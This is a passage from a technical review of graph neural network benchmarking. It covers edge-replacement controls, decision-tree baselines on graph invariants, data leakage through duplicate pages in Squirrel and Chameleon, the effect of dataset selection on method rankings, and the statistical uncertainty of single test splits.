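Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used the regular-graph control on three molecule datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, where the task is to predict whether a compound inhibits HIV (ogbg-molhiv), enters the brain from the blood (ogbg-molbbbp) or blocks the enzyme BACE-1 (ogbg-molbace). They replaced the chemical bonds with a Cayley graph, a regular graph derived from a mathematical group that has few edges but short paths between all nodes. Its pattern is fixed in advance, so it contains nothing about the molecule's chemistry. They trained GIN, GAT and GraphConv, another simple message-passing network, on both the chemical bonds and the Cayley graph, and trained DeepSets without edges. The scores are the mean and standard deviation of ROC-AUC over three seeds.

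| Model | Edges | ogbg-molhiv | ogbg-molbbbp | ogbg-molbace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSets | none | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 0.7 | 51.8 ± 2.9 |
| GraphConv | bonds | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 64.1 ± 4.5 | 63.2 ± 4.6 |
| GraphConv | Cayley | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 61.6 ± 4.5 | 56.9 ± 7.5 |
| GIN | bonds | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 66.7 ± 1.3 | 53.4 ± 4.5 |
| GIN | Cayley | 68.6 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 4.0 | 56.9 ± 12.4 |
| GAT | bonds | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.3 |
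| GAT | Cayley | 67.8 ± 3.5 | 60.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 4.8 |

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that the Cayley graph matched or beat the real one in five of nine comparisons. It had the higher mean in three, and in the other two, both on ogbg-molhiv, its mean was lower by about a point or less. On ogbg-molbbbp the real graph did better every time, by up to eight points. On ogbg-molhiv all three networks beat DeepSets by at least three points, and they did about as well with arbitrary edges as with bonds, so in this experiment the advantage came from passing information between atoms rather than from knowing which atoms were bonded.

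Two other results make it doubtful that this is a property of the dataset. *No Metric to Rule Them All* found that the real edges beat random, complete and empty graphs on ogbg-molhiv, with 100 runs per version instead of three. The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because a Cayley graph is not a random graph, but the one with 100 runs is much more likely to detect a small difference. The networks in the Cayley experiment also seem weak. Decision trees that use only summed atom and bond features, with no neighbourhoods, reach 74.0 on the official split of ogbg-molhiv, above every score in the table. The tie between the two sets of edges may therefore mean only that the GNNs learned little from either.

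### Decision trees on graph invariants

The score of 74.0 comes from *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026). A graph invariant is a number that depends only on how a graph is connected, not on how its nodes are numbered. The Wiener index, for example, is the sum of the shortest-path lengths over all pairs of nodes, which is large for a long chain and small for a dense cluster. Von Moos and colleagues computed a few dozen such numbers for each graph and passed them to XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They could try 150 XGBoost configurations in less time than a GIN took to finish one.

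They compared several inputs on 26 datasets, all with graph-level tasks. The simplest input is the sum of a graph's node features, which include the features of adjacent edges where a dataset has them. Aggregation adds sums taken after one or more rounds of passing features to neighbours without learned weights. After one round, each node's features count once for every neighbour, so a count of carbon atoms becomes a count of the bonds that carbon atoms form. The remaining inputs are the invariants, alone or combined with either kind of feature sum. Higher values in the table are better, except for error measures.

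| Dataset (measure) | Summed features | Aggregation | Invariants only | Aggregation and invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB (accuracy) | 58.7 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| NCI1 (accuracy) | 69.7 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ogbg-molhiv (ROC-AUC) | 74.0 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| BACE (ROC-AUC) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| ZINC (error) | 0.618 | 0.525 | 1.319 | 0.445 |
| Flow, easy version (error) | 3.65 | 1.77 | 3.77 | 1.83 |

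The scores across a row indicate what a task needs. On COLLAB, which has no node features, all the predictive signal comes from the structure. On BACE, which has the same molecules as ogbg-molbace but a different split, every input gives about the same score, so features and structure can replace each other. On ZINC, where the task is predicting a chemical property of small molecules, invariants alone are nearly useless, but adding them to the features clearly improves the result.

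Von Moos and colleagues then compared the trees with published scores of GNNs and graph transformers. On three groups of datasets, including the TUDataset collection and the Long Range Graph Benchmark, the trees with aggregation and invariants were not significantly worse than the best published method. They recommend these trees as a baseline for every new graph dataset. They argue that if invariants add nothing to the features, as on BACE, structure probably plays a marginal role and the dataset is a questionable test of graph learning.

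The study also weakens a common argument for complex GNNs, that a network which can tell more graphs apart should predict better. On 400 pairs of graphs that ordinary message passing cannot distinguish, a subset of four invariants separated 292 pairs, the same number as the full set. But on ZINC, adding the four to aggregation gave an error of 0.516, against 0.445 with the full set.

The GNN scores in this comparison come from the literature, so they have all the problems of copied baselines. Von Moos and colleagues caution that a gain from adding invariants only suggests that structure matters, because the trees may benefit from the extra numbers in other ways. The method also does not cover node classification, the task in most of the disputed cases above.

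### What a tie means

If an MLP and a GNN score the same after equal tuning, either the task does not need the graph or the GNN fails to use it. In the first case the dataset is useless for ranking GNNs, but in the second it may be a good benchmark that nobody has solved yet.

Graph structure can look uninformative when GNNs make poor use of it, as on REDDIT-B, a set of graphs of online discussions. *No Metric to Rule Them All* found that GNNs did better there with random edges than with the real ones, and rated the structure uninformative for the task. But Von Moos and colleagues reached 90.3% with trees given only invariants, against 77.8% with the number of nodes alone, so the structure is informative. The trees also beat every published model by a wide margin on the Flow datasets, where the task is to compute how much can pass through a network. The edges clearly matter there, since aggregation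 halves the error.

One tuned model that uses the edges and clearly beats the best edge-free model is enough to show that the graph helps. No experiment can prove that the graph doesn't help, because a better model may always appear. The evidence that a task doesn't need the graph grows stronger as more kinds of model fail to gain from the edges, provided that these models are well tuned and can exploit graph structure on other datasets.

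Researchers can test whether a model is able to use edges with a task whose answer lies only in the edges. Katsman and colleagues built a random graph of 1,000 nodes, gave each node meaningless features, and had models predict missing edges. The MLP scored 49.1, about the same as guessing, and the tuned GCN scored 54.7. Because the GCN did only slightly better than guessing, its failure to gain from another dataset's edges would be weak evidence that those edges are useless.

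Another check is to keep the real edges and replace the features with noise. On PubMed, Navarro and colleagues' GCN still reached 76.23% this way, far above chance for three topics. The GCN can therefore extract a lot of information about a paper's topic from the citations, but the paper's words already supply it, so the graph is redundant. On Amazon Photo, a GIN scored 89.92% with noise features, an MLP 88.73% with real ones, and a GIN with both real features and edges 94.04%, so on that dataset the features and the edges each add information that the other lacks.

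*No Metric to Rule Them All* also proposes a measure that needs no trained model, called mode complementarity. It computes a distance between every two nodes $u$ and $v$ in two ways, from the edges ($d_S$) and from the features ($d_F$), scales each so that the largest distance is 1, and averages the difference over the $n$ nodes of a graph:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{u \neq v}\big|d_S(u,v) - d_F(u,v)\big|.$$

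A value near 0 means that nodes close in the graph also have similar features, so the graph and the features largely provide the same information. The measure ignores the labels, so a high value doesn't show that the extra information helps with the task. The measure is most useful for finding datasets like REDDIT-B, whose graphs vary widely in structure although the GNNs gained nothing from that structure. For these datasets, the paper suggests keeping the graphs and looking for a better task.

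The outcome also depends on how many labels the models get. On PubMed's standard split, with 60 labelled papers, the GCN scored 78.8% and the MLP 74.2% in older results. Navarro and colleagues' tie at almost 89% probably comes from a much larger training set. With few labels, an MLP has too few examples to learn which words matter, and the GCN makes up for this by using the citations. Whether PubMed is a reasonable test of GNNs may therefore depend on the split.

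## Choose the set of datasets

Dozens of datasets remain after excluding those that cannot test a claim, and most papers report results on only a few of them. The choice of those few can determine which method appears to perform best.

### How many tables one can print

Luo and colleagues compared methods on 18 node classification datasets. There are 816 ways to choose three of them. Suppose a new method leads on four of the 18 and loses on the other 14. Four of the 816 sets contain only datasets on which it leads, so by choosing one of these sets, its developers could truthfully report that it wins on all three. In another 84 sets, it wins on two. If the developers chose three datasets at random, the method would win on all three about once in 200 draws and on none 45% of the time.

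The same freedom exists with real scores. On the eight smaller homophilous graphs in that comparison, the retuned GCN has the best mean on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Coauthor Physics. GAT leads on Amazon Computers and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and GraphSAGE leads on Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS. GCN would therefore rank first on every dataset in a paper that used only the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, but behind both GAT and GraphSAGE on every dataset in a paper that used Amazon Photo, Coauthor CS and WikiCS. All of these gaps are smaller than one point, which is easy to miss in a table that prints the best score in bold.

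Researchers can bias their choice of datasets without bad faith. They may copy the list from the paper they want to beat, leave out graphs that don't fit on their hardware, or adjust a design until it works on the graphs at hand and then report those graphs. Fixing the list before the first run and reporting every result on it removes most of the freedom to select favorable datasets, but it does not help if the whole list suits one kind of model.

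### Homophily and what a GCN filters out

A GCN averages the features of neighbouring nodes, so a set of homophilous graphs should favour it. In *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025) derived a formula for this effect in linear GNNs, which mix features along the edges and then apply one set of learned weights, with no ReLU in between.

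The derivation starts from the graph's Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $A$ has a 1 for every edge and $D$ holds the number of neighbours of each node. Each eigenvector of $L$ is a pattern on the graph, with one number per node. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$, between 0 and 2, measures how much the pattern changes between neighbouring nodes. Patterns with $\lambda$ near 0 are smooth, while those with $\lambda$ near 2 flip sign across most edges. A GNN layer multiplies each pattern by a factor that depends on $\lambda$. For a GCN the factor is proportional to $1 - \lambda/2$, so the layer keeps smooth patterns and suppresses the ones that flip.

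Ayday and colleagues assume that the labels are a linear function of hidden features plus noise. Let $\lambda^*_i$ be the strength of pattern $i$ in those hidden features, $\tilde\lambda_i$ its strength in the vectors that the network computes, and $c$ the noise variance divided by the number of training labels. The expected squared error then simplifies to

$$R = \sum_i \frac{c\,\tilde\lambda_i^2 + c^2\,\lambda^*_i}{(\tilde\lambda_i + c)^2}.$$

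A single pattern with $\lambda^* = 1$ and $c = 0.1$ adds 0.09 to the error if the network passes it on at full strength ($\tilde\lambda = 1$), 0.275 if the network weakens it to 0.1, and 1 if the network deletes it. Ten times as many labels would reduce $c$ to 0.01 and the error from the weakened pattern to less than 0.02. The error from the deleted pattern would stay at 1, because no amount of training data restores a pattern that the filter has removed.

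Homophily determines which patterns matter for predicting the labels. The analysis sets $\lambda^*_i = q - (2q-1)\lambda_i/2$, where $q = 1$ is a perfectly homophilous graph and $q = 0$ a perfectly heterophilous one. The labels depend mostly on smooth patterns, which a GCN keeps, when $q = 1$, and mostly on patterns that a GCN suppresses when $q = 0$. PPNP, which spreads information by a version of PageRank, keeps only smooth patterns. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give each step of the spreading and keeps some of the rough patterns too. Networks built on Chebyshev polynomials keep the smoothest and roughest patterns but handle those in between poorly. How these models rank therefore depends on where the chosen datasets lie between $q = 0$ and $q = 1$.

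Homophily alone does not determine how well a GCN performs, however. In one experiment, Ayday and colleagues combined two separate copies of Cora into one dataset and labelled each paper by the copy it belongs to, so every edge links nodes of the same class. A GCN did no better than guessing, because a paper and its twin have the same features and the same neighbourhood, so the GCN computes the same vector for both. In another experiment, they added edges between nodes of different classes to Squirrel, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, and GCN's accuracy rose. When they did the same to Cora, accuracy first fell, then began to recover once the largest eigenvalue was small enough. This fits the worked example, since the factor $1 - \lambda/2$ is zero only at $\lambda = 2$. When no eigenvalue is that large, the GCN weakens the rough patterns but does not remove them.

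The deleted patterns, for which $\tilde\lambda_i = 0$, also give a score for real datasets, which is the share of the label information that no linear readout of the GCN's vectors can reproduce. Cora and CiteSeer have low scores, Actor an intermediate one, and another Wikipedia graph a high one. On that last graph, a GCN did badly, and a model that concatenated the edges and features instead of multiplying them did much better. Cora and CiteSeer are thus among the most favorable datasets for a GCN.

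The formula is exact only under strong assumptions, above all that the hidden and observed features both split into the graph's own patterns. Ayday and colleagues found the same trends with ordinary non-linear networks, which supports the direction of the effects but not their size. One homophily value per dataset is also crude, because homophily varies within a graph, both from node to node and between near and distant neighbours (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*).

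### Duplicate pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

Researchers long relied on six datasets to show progress on heterophilous graphs: Squirrel, Chameleon, Actor, Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, which Pei and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020. Many specialised GNNs beat the classic ones on these datasets. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) found that much of this lead on Squirrel and Chameleon came from a defect in the data.

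In both graphs, the nodes are English Wikipedia articles, the edges are links between them, and the features record which nouns an article contains. The original task was to predict an article's average monthly traffic. Pei and colleagues turned this into node classification by sorting the traffic figures into five classes.

Platonov and colleagues found groups of nodes with the same traffic and the same neighbours. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes, all with a traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. One in Chameleon has 92 nodes with a traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Two pages in a natural graph may well share their neighbours, but it is very unlikely that such pages would repeatedly have the same traffic too, since traffic is a whole number between 0 and about 850,000. The duplicates have only outgoing links. For almost every group, there is also one node with the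 same traffic and outgoing links but with some incoming links as well. Platonov and colleagues suspect that this node is the real page and the others are errors.

Random splits scatter each group of duplicates over the training, validation and test data. A model can then classify a test page by finding a training page with the same neighbours and copying its label, without learning anything about Wikipedia. GraphSAGE's accuracy suggests that this happens. It classified 51.7% of the duplicates correctly on Squirrel, compared with 34.7% of the other nodes, and 74.9% compared with 46.2% on Chameleon.

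Removing the duplicates cut Squirrel from 5,201 nodes to 2,223 and Chameleon from 2,277 to 890. Platonov and colleagues then evaluated 17 models on the original and filtered versions of both datasets. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models in percent and their rank among the 17. The first four models listed are specialised.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Rank | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered | Rank |
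|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 | 1 → 10 | 77.9 | 40.6 | 1 → 4 |
| GloGNN | 61.2 | 35.1 | 3 → 14 | 70.0 | 25.9 | 3 → 17 |
| JacobiConv | 46.2 | 29.7 | 5 → 17 | 68.3 | 39.0 | 4 → 10 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 | 4 → 1 | 64.2 | 41.9 | 5 → 1 |
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 | 6 → 2 | 50.2 | 40.9 | 10 → 3 |
| GraphSAGE | 35.8 | 36.1 | 9 → 9 | 50.2 | 37.8 | 9 → 13 |

The second-best model on the original Squirrel is a plain network without message passing. Its input is a page's features and a row of zeros and ones marking the page's neighbours. Duplicates have identical rows, so the network can exploit the leak by matching them directly. It scored 65.5% on the original graph and 38.4% on the filtered one.

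The new ranking is not much more reliable than the old one. On the filtered Chameleon, FAGCN leads GCN by one point, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 4.1. A network that uses no edges reaches 36.6% on the filtered Squirrel, against 41.1% for the best model. The experiment shows that the big leads came mostly from leakage, but these two graphs are too small and too hard to show which model handles heterophily best. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are even smaller, with 183 to 251 nodes each, and one class in Texas has only one node.

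Platonov and colleagues therefore built five larger heterophilous datasets of 10,000 to 49,000 nodes. Besides Roman-Empire and Amazon-ratings, they are Minesweeper, a grid in which the model must find the mines; Tolokers, a network of crowd workers some of whom the platform has banned; and Questions, made from a question-answering website. To check that the graphs are heterophilous, they used a corrected measure, since the plain share of edges between same-class nodes can mislead:

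$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}.$$

Here $h_{edge}$ is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and $p_k$ is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. In Minesweeper, 68% of edges join cells of the same kind, but this doesn't indicate homophily. Mines make up 20% of the cells and are placed at random, so chance alone would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The corrected value is 0.01.

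On the five new datasets, standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places. FSGNN was the only specialised model that did well on all five, and some specialised models did worse than a network that ignores the graph's edges. On Roman-Empire, that network scored 65.9%, while the specialised H2GCN scored 60.1%. One idea from the specialised literature, keeping a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors, did help. Adding it to GAT raised the score on Roman-Empire from 80.9% to 88.8%.

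However, Platonov and colleagues gave each standard GNN in this comparison skip connections, normalisation and a small two-layer network after every message-passing step. The GCN of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, which lacks these additions, scored lower on Roman-Empire than all eight specialised models in Platonov's table. The result is therefore strong evidence that the specialised designs were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that their way of aggregating neighbours is worse, since the same additions might improve the specialised models too.

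Luo and colleagues use the filtered versions of Squirrel and Chameleon. Other papers still lead with the originals. For example, *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports results on the originals in its main table and the filtered results in an appendix.

### Different groups, different winners

Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, tested graph-aware logistic regression (GLR), which is not a neural network, on 13 networks of varied size, density and homophily. GLR joins each node's row of the adjacency matrix to its feature vector and fits an ordinary logistic regression to the result. The same combination helped on Ayday and colleagues' Wikipedia graph. They compared GLR with eight GNNs and six simpler methods, running each model three times on every cross-validation fold.

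GLR had the best average rank of the 15 models, 3.23. H2GCN was second with 3.38, and GCN averaged 8.62. The table shows accuracies in percent on six of the networks. Wikivitals and Wikivitals+ consist of Wikipedia articles. A dash means training took more than five hours.

| Network | GCN | H2GCN | Logistic regression, features only | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.2 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
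| CiteSeer | 73.9 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| Cornell | 42.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Wikivitals | 79.4 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Wikivitals+ | 81.6 | – | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 61.2 | 62.5 | 54.6 | 67.7 |

If Delarue and colleagues had used only the three citation networks, GLR would have looked unremarkable, placing tenth on Cora and CiteSeer and fourth on PubMed. On the four networks of Wikipedia articles, it came first on three and second on the other. They attribute the contrast to what they call feature homophily, the average similarity between the features of linked nodes. In the citation networks, linked nodes share labels but not many words, and GNNs do well there. On networks in the upper half of feature homophily, GLR's average rank improves to 1.7, compared with 3.7 for H2GCN.

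GLR's overall first place depends on one dataset, Wikivitals+, where H2GCN ran out of time. Delarue and colleagues gave the lowest rank to every model that did so, which is a defensible way to penalise slow models. Without Wikivitals+, the average rank is about 2.7 for H2GCN and 3.4 for GLR, so H2GCN overtakes GLR. GLR's lead on some networks may also not hold against better baselines. On Amazon Photo, it ranks first with 94.0%, ahead of a GCN at 89.8%, but the retuned GCN of Luo and colleagues reaches 96.1%, though on its own split.

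The swings are even larger when the task concerns whole graphs. *OpenGLT* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 GNNs on 26 datasets from four areas: social networks, biology, chemistry and the counting of small shapes such as cycles. Each model got 200 tuning trials. The table shows five of the models. GMT merges nodes into clusters. GNN-AK+ runs a network on the neighbourhood around every node, and I2GNN does the same after marking the central node and one of its neighbours. MOSGSL rebuilds the edges during training. The first four rows give accuracy in percent, and the last two give error, where lower is better. A dash means the model ran out of memory.

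| Dataset | GCN | GMT | GNN-AK+ | I2GNN | MOSGSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-MULTI (film casts) | 46.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | – | 50.7 |
| COLLAB (co-authors) | 76.4 | 81.6 | – | – | 82.8 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 81.6 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 80.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| counting triangles | 0.440 | 0.425 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.541 |
| counting six-node paths | 0.616 | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.663 |

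I2GNN would rank first in a paper that tested only shape counting, since its error on triangles is hundreds of times smaller than GCN's. But it is more than five points behind GCN on NCI1, and it does not run on three of the four social network datasets. MOSGSL is the best of the 16 models on COLLAB and among the worst on triangles. The missing results are partly due to hardware, since Li and colleagues used graphics cards with 11 GB of memory.

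They also correlated each model's scores with graph properties such as density and clustering, to see whether any property predicts which model does well. Most models did worse on denser graphs, but no property correlated significantly with the scores of every model. A researcher therefore cannot pick one graph per structural type and assume that the results will hold for the others.

Adding up wins across all 26 datasets would also be misleading because 13 of them are counting tasks that use the same 5,000 artificial graphs with different targets. A model that is good at counting shapes would get half of the possible wins from one collection of graphs. Reporting results by group, as Li and colleagues do in their tables, avoids this.

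Equal tuning within a study does not guarantee strong baselines either. On ENZYMES, the best of the 16 models reached 53.2% and GCN reached 46.5%. Both scored below the MLP that Dwivedi and colleagues had trained on the same dataset, though the folds may have differed. When every model scores below an MLP, their ranking is weak evidence of which one uses protein structure best.

### Graphs made to order

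Real datasets differ in many ways at once. Cornell is smaller than Cora, less homophilous and much more unbalanced, so if a different GNN wins on each, there are several possible causes. Synthetic graphs allow researchers to change one property and hold the others fixed. The best-known tool for this, GraphWorld (Palowitch et al., 2022), generates large numbers of graphs from a random model with adjustable settings, so researchers can plot how each GNN's performance changes with a setting.

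A simple random graph model divides the nodes into classes and draws each possible edge with one probability inside a class and another between classes. With two classes of 500 nodes and probabilities of 0.016 and 0.004, a node has on average eight neighbours in its own class and two in the other, so homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, is about 80%. Swapping the two probabilities lowers homophily to 20% without changing the number of nodes, the average number of neighbours or the features. If two graph neural networks swap ranks between these settings, homophily is the cause.

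An answer obtained on generated graphs holds only for graphs like them. Delarue and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that synthetic graphs do not reproduce the full complexity of real ones. Ayday and colleagues point out that the random model used in most theoretical studies is biased because it draws both the edges and the features from the same classes. The two therefore always agree, which is when a GCN does best. Changing a real graph step by step, as they did with the edges of Cora and Squirrel, is a compromise between using generated and real graphs. It keeps the real features, but each added edge changes the number of neighbours as well as the homophily.

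### GraphBench

With a shared, fixed collection, people who propose new methods don't choose the datasets they test on. The newest large attempt is *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, December 2025). It has 38 datasets from social networks, chip design, electronic circuits, combinatorial optimisation, predicting how fast solvers for logic problems will run, algorithmic reasoning and weather forecasting. The tasks cover nodes, edges and whole graphs, and some require the model to generate a graph. Each dataset comes with a split, a scoring rule and tuning scripts.

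Some datasets deliberately use test data that differ from the training data, either by being later in time or by containing larger problems. In the social network task, the test data are later. The nodes are users of Bluesky, a platform for short posts, and the model must predict how many likes, replies and reposts a user's future posts will typically get. Stoll and colleagues ordered the posts by time and split them into consecutive periods containing 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% of the posts. A model trains on interactions from the first period and engagement in the second, and is tested on predicting engagement in the last. Because interactions accumulate, the test graph is also denser than the training graph. GraphLand, another recent collection, also has time-based splits, but Stoll and colleagues note that its social graphs mostly record fixed friendships.

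The baselines include an MLP, DeepSets, GIN, improved versions of classic GNNs and a graph transformer. On the Bluesky reply graph, the mean error was 0.725 for the MLP, 0.694 for a plain GNN and 0.669 for an improved GIN, so the graph helps. But even the best model explains only about 17% of the variation in likes on the three Bluesky graphs, against at most 15% for an MLP. The choice of measure also matters. On the quote graph, the plain GNN explains slightly more of the variation in replies than the improved GIN (13.4% against 12.6%), but the improved GIN ranks users far better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.19.

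GraphBench leaves out molecules and citation networks, which its developers consider overrepresented elsewhere. This makes sense for variety, but GraphBench scores can't be checked against the long published record, and they don't measure performance on drug discovery, one of the main uses of GNNs. The listed baselines do not include a simple non-neural model such as GLR or decision trees. For the Bluesky graphs, Stoll and colleagues left out positional encodings because of the size of the data, and one of the improved GNNs ran out of memory on two of the three. Those three graphs also share a platform and a prediction task, and the circuit datasets, which come in versions with 5, 7 and 10 components, share a simulator. The 38 datasets therefore provide far fewer than 38 independent tests, and a method that does best on every circuit dataset has shown an advantage in only one area.

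## Split the data, and repeat the split

After choosing the datasets, researchers must decide which nodes to use for training and which for testing. For Cora, most papers reuse the fixed split from 2016. In 2018, Shchur and colleagues measured how much the ranking of methods depends on using that split.

### One hundred splits of eight datasets

"Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation" compared four GNNs: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and MoNet, which extends GCN by learning how to weight the neighbours. It also tested an MLP, logistic regression, and label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and ignores the features. Four of the eight datasets were citation networks: Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora with 67 topics. The paper introduced the other four, two co-author networks and two Amazon networks, which later studies adopted.

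For each dataset, they drew 100 random splits, each with 20 nodes per class for training, 30 per class for validation and the rest for testing. They trained every model on every split from 20 different sets of initial weights, which makes 2,000 runs per model and dataset.

Shchur and colleagues also trained all the models in the same way. In the original papers, GCN was trained for at most 200 epochs, GAT for up to 100,000 and GraphSAGE for ten. They used the same optimiser for every model and stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for 50 epochs. They searched the same grid of learning rates, widths, dropout rates and weight penalties for every model, with the same cap on the number of weights. For each model, they kept the configuration with the best average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and used it on all eight datasets.

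The table gives mean accuracies in percent. The GraphSAGE column is for the version that averages the neighbours' vectors, the best of the three tested.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | MoNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| CiteSeer | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| PubMed | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Cora-Full | 62.2 | 51.9 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| Coauthor CS | 91.1 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
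| Coauthor Physics | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 82.6 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.2 | 85.7 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

Each of the four models has the highest mean accuracy on at least one dataset, and on seven of the eight datasets the best model leads the next by less than one percentage point. To rank the models overall, Shchur and colleagues set the best accuracy on each split to 100% and expressed the other models' accuracies relative to it. GCN, the simplest model, averaged 99.4%, followed by MoNet at 99.0%, GraphSAGE at 98.3% and GAT at 95.9%.

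GAT ranks low for two reasons. A small share of its runs on the Amazon networks started from bad weights and never recovered, and it trails GCN by ten points on Cora-Full. Its settings came from graphs with seven and six classes, so a search on Cora-Full itself might have closed part of that gap. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the four models perform about equally well than that GCN is the best.

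### The same sizes, another draw

In a smaller experiment, Shchur and colleagues ran the models on the usual split of the three citation networks and on one other random split with the same numbers of training, validation and test papers. The last two columns repeat the averages over 100 splits.

| Dataset | GCN, usual split | GAT, usual split | GCN, other split | GAT, other split | GCN, 100 splits | GAT, 100 splits |
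|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.9 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| CiteSeer | 69.5 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| PubMed | 79.0 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 77.8 | 78.7 |

On the usual split, GAT led on Cora and CiteSeer, and GCN led on PubMed. On the other split, GCN led on Cora and CiteSeer, and MoNet led on PubMed with 70.7%. A paper that used only one of these splits would have recommended either GAT or GCN for Cora, depending on the split.

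The other split was unusual, at least for PubMed, where GCN's 69.5% is nearly three standard deviations below its mean over 100 splits. The experiment therefore shows how far a ranking can move rather than how far it usually moves. The averages are also not strictly comparable with results on the usual split, because they cover only the largest connected part of each graph, which leaves out more than a third of CiteSeer.

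### What 1,000 test papers can settle

Suppose a model would classify a share $p$ of all papers like these correctly. Its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen test papers then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. GAT's lead of 0.9 points on the usual Cora split amounts to nine papers out of 1,000, less than one standard error of either score.

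The formula assumes that errors on different papers are independent, but papers that cite each other tend to be right or wrong together. Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*, derived a correction. If errors on linked nodes have an average correlation $\rho$, and the test set contains $|L|$ linked pairs, counting each link in both directions, then the variance of the error rate is

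$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 + \rho\,\frac{|L|}{n}\right].$$

A random draw of 1,000 papers from Cora contains about 1,450 such pairs. An illustrative correlation of 0.2 raises the standard error from 1.2 to 1.4 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat higher, because the formula treats unlinked papers as independent, but a GCN also mixes information between two papers that cite the same third paper.

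The difference between two models' scores is more precise than either score, because both models are tested on the same papers. An unusually easy test set raises both scores, and only the papers on which the models disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, of 1,000 test papers, GAT alone classifies 45 correctly and GCN alone 36. GAT leads by nine papers, or 0.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about √81 = 9 papers, also 0.9 points. If each model had a separate test set of 1,000 papers, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Even on a shared test set, two equally good models would often differ by 0.9 points.

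The error matters more when many people use the same test set. If 20 equally good methods each have 0.6 points of luck in their scores that the others do not share, as in the paired example, the best will on average appear about 1.2 points better than the typical one. If researchers publish the winners, discard the losers and build the next design on a winner, the published methods will increasingly suit those 1,000 test papers. Shchur and colleagues argue that this set-up favours whichever model overfits the most.

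Their results fit that argument but do not prove it. On Cora, GAT's lead over GCN shrank from 0.9 points on the usual split to 0.3 on average. On CiteSeer, GAT went from 1.5 points ahead to 0.5 behind. A lucky draw in 2016 could have produced the same pattern without any selection afterwards. The image benchmarks that Møllersen and Holsbø cite give some reason for optimism, because the best methods kept their order on new test sets.

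### Why a larger test set is not enough

Testing on more nodes reduces the sampling error but not the variation caused by the choice of training nodes. On PubMed, the random splits of Shchur and colleagues have about 19,600 test papers, so the standard error would be only 0.3 points if the papers were independent. But GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over the 2,000 runs, compared with 0.5 points on the usual split, where only the initial weights changed. Most of the variation must therefore come from the choice of the 60 labeled training papers.

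The random split also determines the homophily of the test nodes, meaning the average share of their neighbours that belong to the same class. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of model and dataset on 200 random test folds each, and accuracy rose with homophily in all nine. For one model on Cora, accuracy was about 0.7 points higher for each 0.01 increase in homophily, and homophily explained 29% of the variation in accuracy between folds. On Actor, it explained 2%.

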